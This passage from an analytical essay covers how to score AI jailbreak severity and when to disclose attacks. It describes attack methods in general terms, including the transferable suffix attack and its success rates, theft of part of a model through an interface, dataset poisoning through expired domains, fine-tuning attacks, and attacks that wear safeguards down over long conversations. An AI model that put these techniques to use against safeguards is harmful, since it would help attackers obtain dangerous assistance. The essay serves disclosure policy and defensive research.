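| What is being judged | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the attacker | Capability gain beyond existing tools | "Unlocks": how dangerous the content is, and whether it is available elsewhere |
| Range of uses | Breadth across cyber tasks and targets | Universality across prompts and subjects |
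| Length of the interaction | No separate axis | Depth: one exchange, a conversation or a long agent task |
| Effort needed for an attack | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| Access to the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |

Depth is a useful addition because an agent that stays jailbroken through a long task can do much more of an attacker's work than a chatbot that gives one bad answer. A deeper jailbreak can also take longer to achieve, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Fable 5. But CNAS gives no scores and no rule for combining its axes, so two officials could rate a jailbreak the same on all four and still disagree about its severity.

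0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI models, ranks jailbreak techniques with a numerical system. *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes three main dimensions of this system, the first of which is a technique's "blast radius", or its reach across models. On this dimension, a jailbreak that works on five companies' models is worse than one that works on a single model. It might be less serious on Anthropic's scale, because if attackers can get the same help from all five models, each adds little to what the other four provide. 0DIN's approach is more useful to a coordinator deciding how many companies to warn, while Anthropic's shows a company how much danger its own model adds.

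The security non-profit OWASP is developing a broader system, AIVSS, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data and misaligned agents. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recommends combining jailbreak scoring with work at a body like OWASP, so that researchers do not have to translate between different companies' scales. Its author has a stake in this as a founding member of AIVSS, but the founders also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several government agencies.

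The industry's own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, has since taken a step towards a common scale. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a rating system similar to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak's capability gain, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. In late November, Anthropic still described its own scale as an early draft.

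### Who should do the grading?

Anthropic's draft does not assign grading to an independent body, and the company plans to use the scores to decide how it responds to new jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors scoring their own flaws, as some do, and warns that a scale run by the companies it applies to will have a credibility problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that AI developers alone decide how soon to update their safeguards, so a low score can also save a company work.

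CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency judge severity. They would collect reports, reproduce each attack and its variations, test it on other companies' models and then rate it. This would provide an independent measure of capability gain, which the two sides lacked in June.

But the government was also a party to the dispute, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer had inflamed tensions and might have contributed to the controls, because the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat". One unnamed source is weak evidence, but published criteria would make it easier to tell whether politics had influenced a decision.

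*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models but was not releasing it publicly. Outsiders therefore cannot compare its criteria with the companies' scales.

Independent experts could check the most disputed score, capability gain, by comparing the jailbroken model's answers with answers from widely available tools, without knowing which were which. If they did not find the jailbroken model's answers more useful, the capability gain would be small. The test would have to be private because the experts would see dangerous answers, but the evaluators could publish the method and the scores.

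### Does the baseline drift upwards?

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, which increases over time. In the Log4Shell example, a lower score makes sense partly because defenders also know about the flaw and can detect it. That reason doesn't apply when a rival company releases a model that finds *unknown* flaws. A jailbreak of the first model then gets a lower score because attackers have a second source of help, even if no one has repaired anything.

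Small gains can also add up without any single jailbreak scoring high. If each new model finds flaws 20% more effectively than the best model already available, then after ten releases the newest model is about 6.2 times as effective as the one at the start (1.2¹⁰), even though no jailbreak has shown a gain of more than 20%.

Weak safeguards at one company may lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at others. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to find. If an attacker can get dangerous help that cheaply from one of those models, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that gives the same help adds little. Anthropic's draft includes other widely available models in the baseline, but leaves unclear whether the baseline covers what they do only after a jailbreak.

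The drift also affects what Fable 5 blocks. Anthropic treats finding a flaw as high-risk if other widely available models cannot easily find it, and as low-risk once they can. A competitor's release can therefore move a request from high-risk to low-risk.

A moving baseline is still useful for deciding what to do about one model. Taking Fable 5 offline does little to stop an attacker who can use GPT-5.5 for the same purpose, and it deprives defenders of a tool. But a low score against that baseline does not mean that the overall danger is low, so evaluators could also score each jailbreak against the tools available on a fixed date. If that second score kept rising while the first stayed low, restricting one product would achieve little, and the government would do better to help likely targets strengthen their defences. CNAS includes such help among its possible responses.

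### Can one number guide both repairs and government action?

A company with several open reports has to decide which to fix first, a process called triage. The best order depends on how long each fix takes as well as on severity. Suppose jailbreak A does three units of harm a day and takes ten days to fix, while jailbreak B does one unit a day and takes one day to fix. If one team handles both and fixes A first, the total harm is 3 × 10 + 1 × 11 = 41. If it fixes B first, the total is 1 × 1 + 3 × 11 = 34. The less severe jailbreak should go first, because fixing it delays the other repair by only a day.

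Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a method that considers the circumstances of each case. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak scores to need the same kind of context. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's production systems. The developer may not know which of these its customers have built, so the customers have to provide part of the assessment.

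A government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know how likely the report is to be true. Suppose each CJS level is five times as serious as the one below. An unconfirmed report of a CJS-4 jailbreak with a 10% chance of being true then carries 2.5 times the expected harm of a confirmed CJS-2 (0.1 × 5² = 2.5). Officials can therefore have good reason to act before anyone has reproduced an attack, which is the best argument for what the government did on 12 June. But the same reasoning supports a short, limited measure that officials review as soon as they have test results.

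Officials also need to consider the harm a restriction would do, which none of Anthropic's four axes measures. Moussouris objected mainly to this harm. She had seen it before, in 2013, when countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added rules on "intrusion software". The rules were so broad that they also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions for defensive work.

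A high score could justify an urgent response short of a ban. CNAS lists several options, including fixing the jailbreak, strengthening the safeguards, limiting access to verified users and, most drastically, a complete shutdown. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and says it will notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. In June 2026 Anthropic had fewer options than CNAS lists, because the order applied only to foreign nationals and Anthropic could not tell which users they were. With a reliable identity check, it could have kept the models available to US citizens while it worked on the new classifier.

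## Should attacks be published?

A severity score can help a company decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak, but the person who found it must decide how much to publish. They can report only which model failed and how often, or they can add a general description of the technique, the code that carries it out, or finished prompts that anyone can paste into a chatbot. Each addition makes the finding easier to check and misuse.

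Researchers have not agreed on a rule for publishing attacks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on text and image models, found that some papers release their code openly, some delay it, and some include a disclosure statement. The survey takes no side, but it calls for a more uniform norm and advises researchers to consider contacting developers before publishing, especially when an attack transfers to the developers' products.

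### The case for publishing

Published attacks are the main reason anyone knows which defences work. Defensive distillation and the thirteen defences broken in 2020 had all been tested by their designers, but only outsiders found the flaws. If those outsiders had reported only to the designers, other teams could not have learned from the mistakes. Publication also lets people check the attacks. Fort could hardly have found the bug in the first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* from a summary of its results.

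Withholding an attack achieves little if someone else is about to find it. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues published a way to copy part of a language model through its public interface. Carlini (2024) reports in *Why I attack* that another group had discovered the attack independently and published it a week later. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but researchers who find a flaw can't assume they are the only ones, and the next person to find it may exploit it rather than publish it.

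Knowing which products fail can also help users make better choices, such as when a hospital chooses a chatbot or an artist chooses a tool to protect their pictures.

Publishing can also put pressure on vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that when private reporting breaks down, some researchers publish anyway to force a quick fix, get attention or retaliate. They cite an independent researcher who publicly revealed six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and treat the case as a warning to vendors that make legal threats or go back on their commitments. Under its policy, Transluce may give no advance notice to developers that retaliate against researchers or don't offer them safe harbour.

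### The case against

Publishing an attack puts pressure on a vendor only if the vendor can do something about it. A vendor can block a particular jailbreak on its own servers, but it can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Attacks can also work on models other than the one they were made for. The best-known case is the 2023 suffix attack by Zou and colleagues, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request. TechTalks' *Why universal adversarial attacks against LLMs are cause for concern* (2023) gives success rates for strings built on Vicuna, a small open model, and tried on closed ones: 87.9% on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspected that the rates for OpenAI's models were unusually high because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Even so, publishing an attack on an open model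 can expose a closed one. Matt Fredrikson, a member of the team, told Carnegie Mellon University that people can attack a very large closed model by studying smaller, freely available ones.

Some people who would use a published jailbreak have little technical skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and to plan attacks. A finished prompt is much more useful to such a group than a technical paper about gradients.

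*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) plans to release its attack code and trained models without restrictions, but not the prompts they produce, because using a prompt takes no skill or computing power. This distinction is sensible, but it is getting weaker as coding agents become able to run published attack code for people who can't run it themselves.

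### When does disclosure favour attackers?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2019) propose weighing these arguments by asking whether a publication will help attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the same thing anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain little if no adequate fix exists, or if the fix doesn't reach the systems that need it.

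Under the framework, the case for disclosure can differ greatly from one flaw to another. If a bug in a company's interface leaks private data, the company can fix it for every user within days of learning about it, so disclosure mostly helps defenders. Disclosing a jailbreak that gets weapons instructions from an open model mostly helps attackers, because no fix would reach the copies that people already have.

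Shevlane and Dafoe mainly warn against assuming that conclusions from computer security apply to AI. Computer-security researchers argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws, and many concluded that publication usually helps defenders. AI researchers adopted that conclusion along with the field's concepts. But it may not hold for AI, because it depends on patches being available and widely installed.

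### Misuse before the fix

A small example shows how the main considerations trade off. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in a hosted chatbot. If they publish it at once, people misuse it 5 times a day, but the embarrassed company fixes it by day 10. If they report it privately, only the few attackers who find it for themselves can use it. Misuse runs at 0.5 a day, but the company takes until day 60. The totals are

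publish at once: 5 × 10 = 50 misuses

report privately: 0.5 × 60 = 30 misuses.

The private report does less harm in this example, but publication would do less if enough attackers found the flaw on their own. The two totals are equal when the rate of misuse after a private report is 50/60, or about 0.83 a day. At one misuse a day, the private report leads to 60 misuses and publication to 50.

In general, publishing an attack does less harm than withholding it if publication speeds up the fix by a larger factor than it increases misuse. In the example, publication makes the fix six times faster but misuse ten times more frequent, so it does more harm.

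A deadline looks like a way to get the best of both. Suppose the researcher reports privately and promises to publish on day 30. If the threat works and the company has a fix ready that day, the total is 0.5 × 30 = 15. If the company misses the deadline and the researcher publishes, the first 15 misuses are followed by 10 days at 5 a day, which makes 65. That is worse than either of the original choices. With s as the probability that the company meets the deadline, the expected total is

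15s + 65(1 − s) = 65 − 50s.

This is below 30, the total for a private report with no deadline, only if s is above 0.7. A finder who has dealt with the company before may have some idea whether it is that reliable. A finder who gets only an automatic reply from a safety address, as Barton-Cooper did from SpaceXAI, has much less reason for confidence.

### Removing the fix

If nobody can fix the flaw, the speed of repair doesn't matter, and misuses keep accumulating whether or not the attack is published. Over a year, publication leads to 5 × 365 = 1,825 misuses and silence to about 183.

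Rediscovery reduces the benefit of withholding a jailbreak but doesn't eliminate it. If someone else publishes the jailbreak on day 90, the first researcher's silence has still prevented 4.5 misuses a day for 90 days, or 405 in all. On these assumptions, publishing never leads to less misuse than withholding.

When no fix exists, publishing an attack can still lead to less misuse than silence if the warning lets people protect themselves. Suppose that after publication the people at risk take precautions that end all misuse by day 20. Total misuse is then at most 100, compared with 183 for a year of silence. The choice therefore depends largely on whether the potential victims can use the information.

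Carlini argues that the easier a flaw is to patch, the more time its finder should give the system's owners. If nobody can patch it, he favours publishing immediately. His example is a break in AES, a widely used encryption standard. Anyone who had saved encrypted files could then read them, and no new version of AES would change that. Waiting to publish would only let more people send messages they believed to be private.

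The argument for publishing attacks that can't be patched works for encryption because people can stop using a cipher once they know it is broken, whereas secrecy would leave them exposed. It doesn't carry over to a jailbreak that extracts weapons instructions from an open model. The people in danger are the potential victims of those weapons rather than the model's users. They can't protect themselves by choosing another chatbot, so keeping the jailbreak secret protects them.

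Carlini's own history supports this distinction. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a flaw in the enrolment system that, combined with a second flaw in the university's e-mail, could have withdrawn every student who opened a message. A programmer could have patched it, but everyone who had built the system had left long before. He kept the flaw secret for four years because students had no choice about using the system and no other university was going to adopt it, so a warning would have helped only attackers. He also says that patchability is only one consideration, and allows that an exploit that would get someone killed should perhaps stay private.

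### Who heard first

Researchers have made these decisions in very different ways.

| Finding | Who heard before publication | Time they had | Could they fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack on chatbots, 2023 | Companies hosting the closed models | Not stated | The published examples, but not every variant |
| Extraction of ChatGPT's training data, 2023 | OpenAI | 90 days | Yes, by changing the interface |
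| Theft of part of a ChatGPT model, 2024 | OpenAI | Until it had a fix | Yes, by changing the interface |
| Poisoning of image datasets, 2024 | The datasets' owners | Until they had a fix | Yes, for those datasets |
| Attack on Glaze, 2024 | Glaze's makers | Time to check a draft for errors | Not for pictures already online |
| Attack through fine-tuning, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Five weeks from OpenAI's first report to its bounty | Their statements mention no fix |
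| Long conversations with chatbots, 2026 | Nobody | None | Nobody asked them |

Carlini worked on the second to fifth of these, and his account explains why the notice varied so much. He normally publishes attacks that extract training data as soon as he finds them. Nobody can recall the data a released model has memorised, and someone else might train another model on sensitive data during a delay. ChatGPT was the exception because OpenAI ran the service and could change its output.

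The model-stealing attack recovered part of a ChatGPT model for a few hundred dollars. It exploited the way one interface worked, so OpenAI could close that route before publication. Carlini still wanted to publish the paper. The weakness followed from simple linear algebra and the way language models are built, so he thought someone else was bound to find it and might quietly exploit it.

The poisoning attack cost less than $100. Image datasets often consist of links to pictures, and some of the linked domains had expired. An attacker could buy those domains and put new pictures there for models to learn from. After the team warned them, the dataset owners added checks that a picture had not changed. The team again published afterwards, because no single owner could fix poisoning in general.

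In all three cases, the researchers let the company or the owners fix the specific flaw privately, then publicly described the general type of flaw. This is a good rule when the specific flaw can be separated from the general type. It works less well for jailbreaks, where describing the type may give a skilled attacker most of what they need.

The suffix attack shows the difficulty. Zou and colleagues told the companies about it before publishing and expected the examples in the paper to stop working. They wrote that it was important to disclose the research "in full", although they left out complete prompts. TechTalks reported that most providers soon updated their models to block the attack, with no guarantee against another one. Almost three years later, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, still wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack, and pointed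 to its Constitutional Classifiers as relevant work. The advance notice therefore gave companies time to block some strings, but any broader fix took years.

Zou and colleagues also gave reasons for publishing that are weaker now than they were in 2023. They judged the extra harm small "for the time being", because people were already sharing hand-written jailbreaks widely, but they expected the risks to grow as models began to act on their own, which models now do. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak today can't simply reuse the 2023 argument, because the same technique would bypass the safeguards of a much more capable system.

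*No, of Course I Can!* (2025) presents an attack on the fine-tuning services that let customers retrain a company's model. The researchers first told OpenAI about it on 17 January 2025, filed a formal report on 23 January and received a bounty on 21 February. OpenAI and Anthropic each confirmed that they understood the vulnerability and gave permission to publish, though this did not mean they had fixed it. The researchers wanted to forewarn other providers, but those providers had no head start over attackers who read the paper.

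*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over long conversations, attacked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without reporting the attacks to the companies. The paper's reasoning was that the general strategies were already well known and no new technical flaw was involved. That is a fair argument for publishing without an embargo, but a weak one for not reporting the attacks. The exact conversations that succeeded could have helped the companies train their classifiers, and sending them would have taken almost no effort.

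### Publishing the result without the prompt

*ADVERSA* withholds the wording of the successful prompts and the details of two of its test objectives, though other researchers can request them from the author. This keeps the prompts from casual readers, but the author has to decide who counts as a genuine researcher, and anyone turned down can't repeat the experiment.

*From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports how vulnerable several companies' models were to a jailbreak template but leaves out the template itself. The finder sent it privately to the companies they could reach and offered it to any other affected company that got in touch. One stated reason for publishing at all was that every component technique was already in the literature.

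If the parts are public, a description gives experts little they don't already have, and an expert could probably rebuild the template. Withholding the template therefore mainly stops people who can't rebuild it. In the worked example, withholding it could mean closer to 0.5 misuses a day instead of 5.

In July 2026 a jailbreaker known as Pliny said that he had found a universal jailbreak and was withholding it. Withholding a jailbreak protects the public from copycats, and announcing it may prompt the company to look harder. But an announcement alone gives outsiders nothing to test, so they can't tell how many requests the technique unlocks, whether the answers would help anyone, or whether a later update has stopped it. The finder can provide some of this information without revealing the prompt by publishing success rates and letting a trusted third party confirm them.

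Another reason to withhold some prompts is that a company that knows every example can block those examples without fixing the underlying weakness. Transluce therefore reserves the right to keep a few attack strings even from the developer, so that it can later check whether the fix works.

### A benchmark that hides its attacks

In October 2026 the industry consortium MLCommons took this approach much further. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested known jailbreak techniques on eight models with downloadable weights. Across all the models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% of responses to plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The team published the types of attack, the scoring rules and the automated judge's measured error rates, but withheld the prompts, the code and even the names of the specific techniques.

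The team treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm it could realistically cause, not the typical harm. For each subject, it considered how severe and widespread the damage might be and whether the information had any lawful use. It also asked whether attackers lacked information or materials, because publication is more dangerous when information is all they lack. Mass-casualty weapons raised serious concerns on several of these criteria, so the team expects never to publish results on them for individual models.

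Child-safety experts told Maple and colleagues that publishing each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse, even though the content itself has no lawful purpose. The team expects to publish these results in a future version, once it can attach reliable margins of error. For now, it withholds each model's results by subject in every category, because the judge makes too many mistakes and each subject has only 24 original requests. A wrong figure could unfairly damage a company or reassure people about a dangerous model.

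Before publishing, the team sent preliminary results and its disclosure plan to working-group members and outside experts. Under the team's rules, a developer could block publication only if its licence prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

Secrecy also makes results harder to interpret. Three of the five larger models gave *fewer* unsafe answers under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues list several possible explanations, such as genuine robustness, a model that failed to understand the disguised request, or a judge that misread the answer. Other researchers would need the prompts and responses to start telling these apart, or even to check whether the attacks were any good. That check matters because weak attacks have misled this field more than anything else.

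The consortium restricts its complete records to authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and a member organisation has already reviewed the attack code. That is better than asking readers to trust the numbers, but a review by a member is not an outside audit. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, archives its prompts openly, but developers can train on them, which may raise a model's score without making it any safer. Restricted access is probably better for comparing products if independent reviewers have access, but researchers developing defences still need attacks they can analyse.

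### Glaze and Nightshade

The sharpest dispute over notice concerns tools made for artists. Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago developed Glaze and Nightshade, which make small changes to a picture before the artist posts it online. Glaze is meant to stop image generators from learning to imitate the artist's style. Nightshade is meant to make a model that trains on the picture learn wrong associations. Both tools use adversarial perturbations, but here the artist alters the input and the company training the model is the opponent.

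Here the artist has to move first, which reverses the usual order. The artist posts a picture protected with Glaze and can't change the copies that other people download. Anyone who wants to train on it can save a copy, wait for someone to publish an attack, and then strip out the protection. A second version of Glaze might stop the attack, but it can't protect pictures posted with the first. Carlini, who helped write a 2024 paper on breaking Glaze, compares this situation to the AES case.

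He concludes that it was "strictly better" to publish as early as possible. His team sent Zhao's group a draft to check for mistakes, but did not wait for a patch. He believed that each day of delay would have led more artists to post work they wrongly thought was safe.

According to Carlini, Zhao responded to the attack by telling a public chat server with 15,000 members that Carlini didn't care about people. Carlini says Zhao had made a similar remark about his attitude to security the year before. In his reply, *Why I attack*, Carlini admits that he breaks things mostly because he enjoys puzzles, not out of a desire to do good. But he argues that nobody can fix a system without knowing it is broken, and that few others want to do this work. He says he has co-written more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than everyone else in the field combined.

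Carlini and Zhao both have something at stake, since Carlini publishes papers on breaking defences and Zhao's group built the ones that were attacked. But their motives don't determine what the attackers owed the makers.

Glaze's makers have a better argument than the one about motives. They have never depended on Glaze lasting forever. Their website warns that a future algorithm may overcome it and expose art that is already online, and they describe Nightshade's aim as making it more expensive to train on unlicensed pictures. If the purpose is to raise costs, a tool with a known weakness can still be useful while few people know how to exploit it. Publishing the method ends that period for everyone at once. With a few months' notice, the makers could have had a stronger version ready when the attack was published, so that artists would not be left without working protection.

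How much harm the delay would do depends on how artists respond to the news. Suppose they post 100 protected pictures a day and the makers ask for 60 days. If every artist would stop posting after a warning, the delay exposes 6,000 more pictures, and Carlini is right. But many artists have to show their work online to earn a living. If 80% would keep posting, the warning keeps only 1,200 pictures offline, and the other 4,800 go up with a protection that anyone can now remove.

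Carlini can answer that those 4,800 pictures were never safe, because a patient opponent would have stored them and waited for an attack. That is true of an opponent who cares about one particular artist, but less clearly true of a company that collects billions of pictures and may not bother to go back and clean them. The case for delay is stronger with Nightshade, since a company that trains on altered pictures before an attack appears might have to retrain its model. Delay therefore has some value even if the protection eventually fails.

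So "strictly better" goes too far, but the makers' case for a long embargo is also weak. Carlini says the attack was quite simple, which makes it likely that others would have found it. An artist deciding today whether to post a picture also can't consent to a risk that only two research groups know about.

The attackers could have announced at once that Glaze could be removed, let an independent group confirm it on pictures that group chose, and withheld the details for a few weeks while the makers worked on an update. Artists would have had the information they needed on the first day. Opponents would still have learned that an attack existed, and this one was simple enough that some of them might have found it from that alone.
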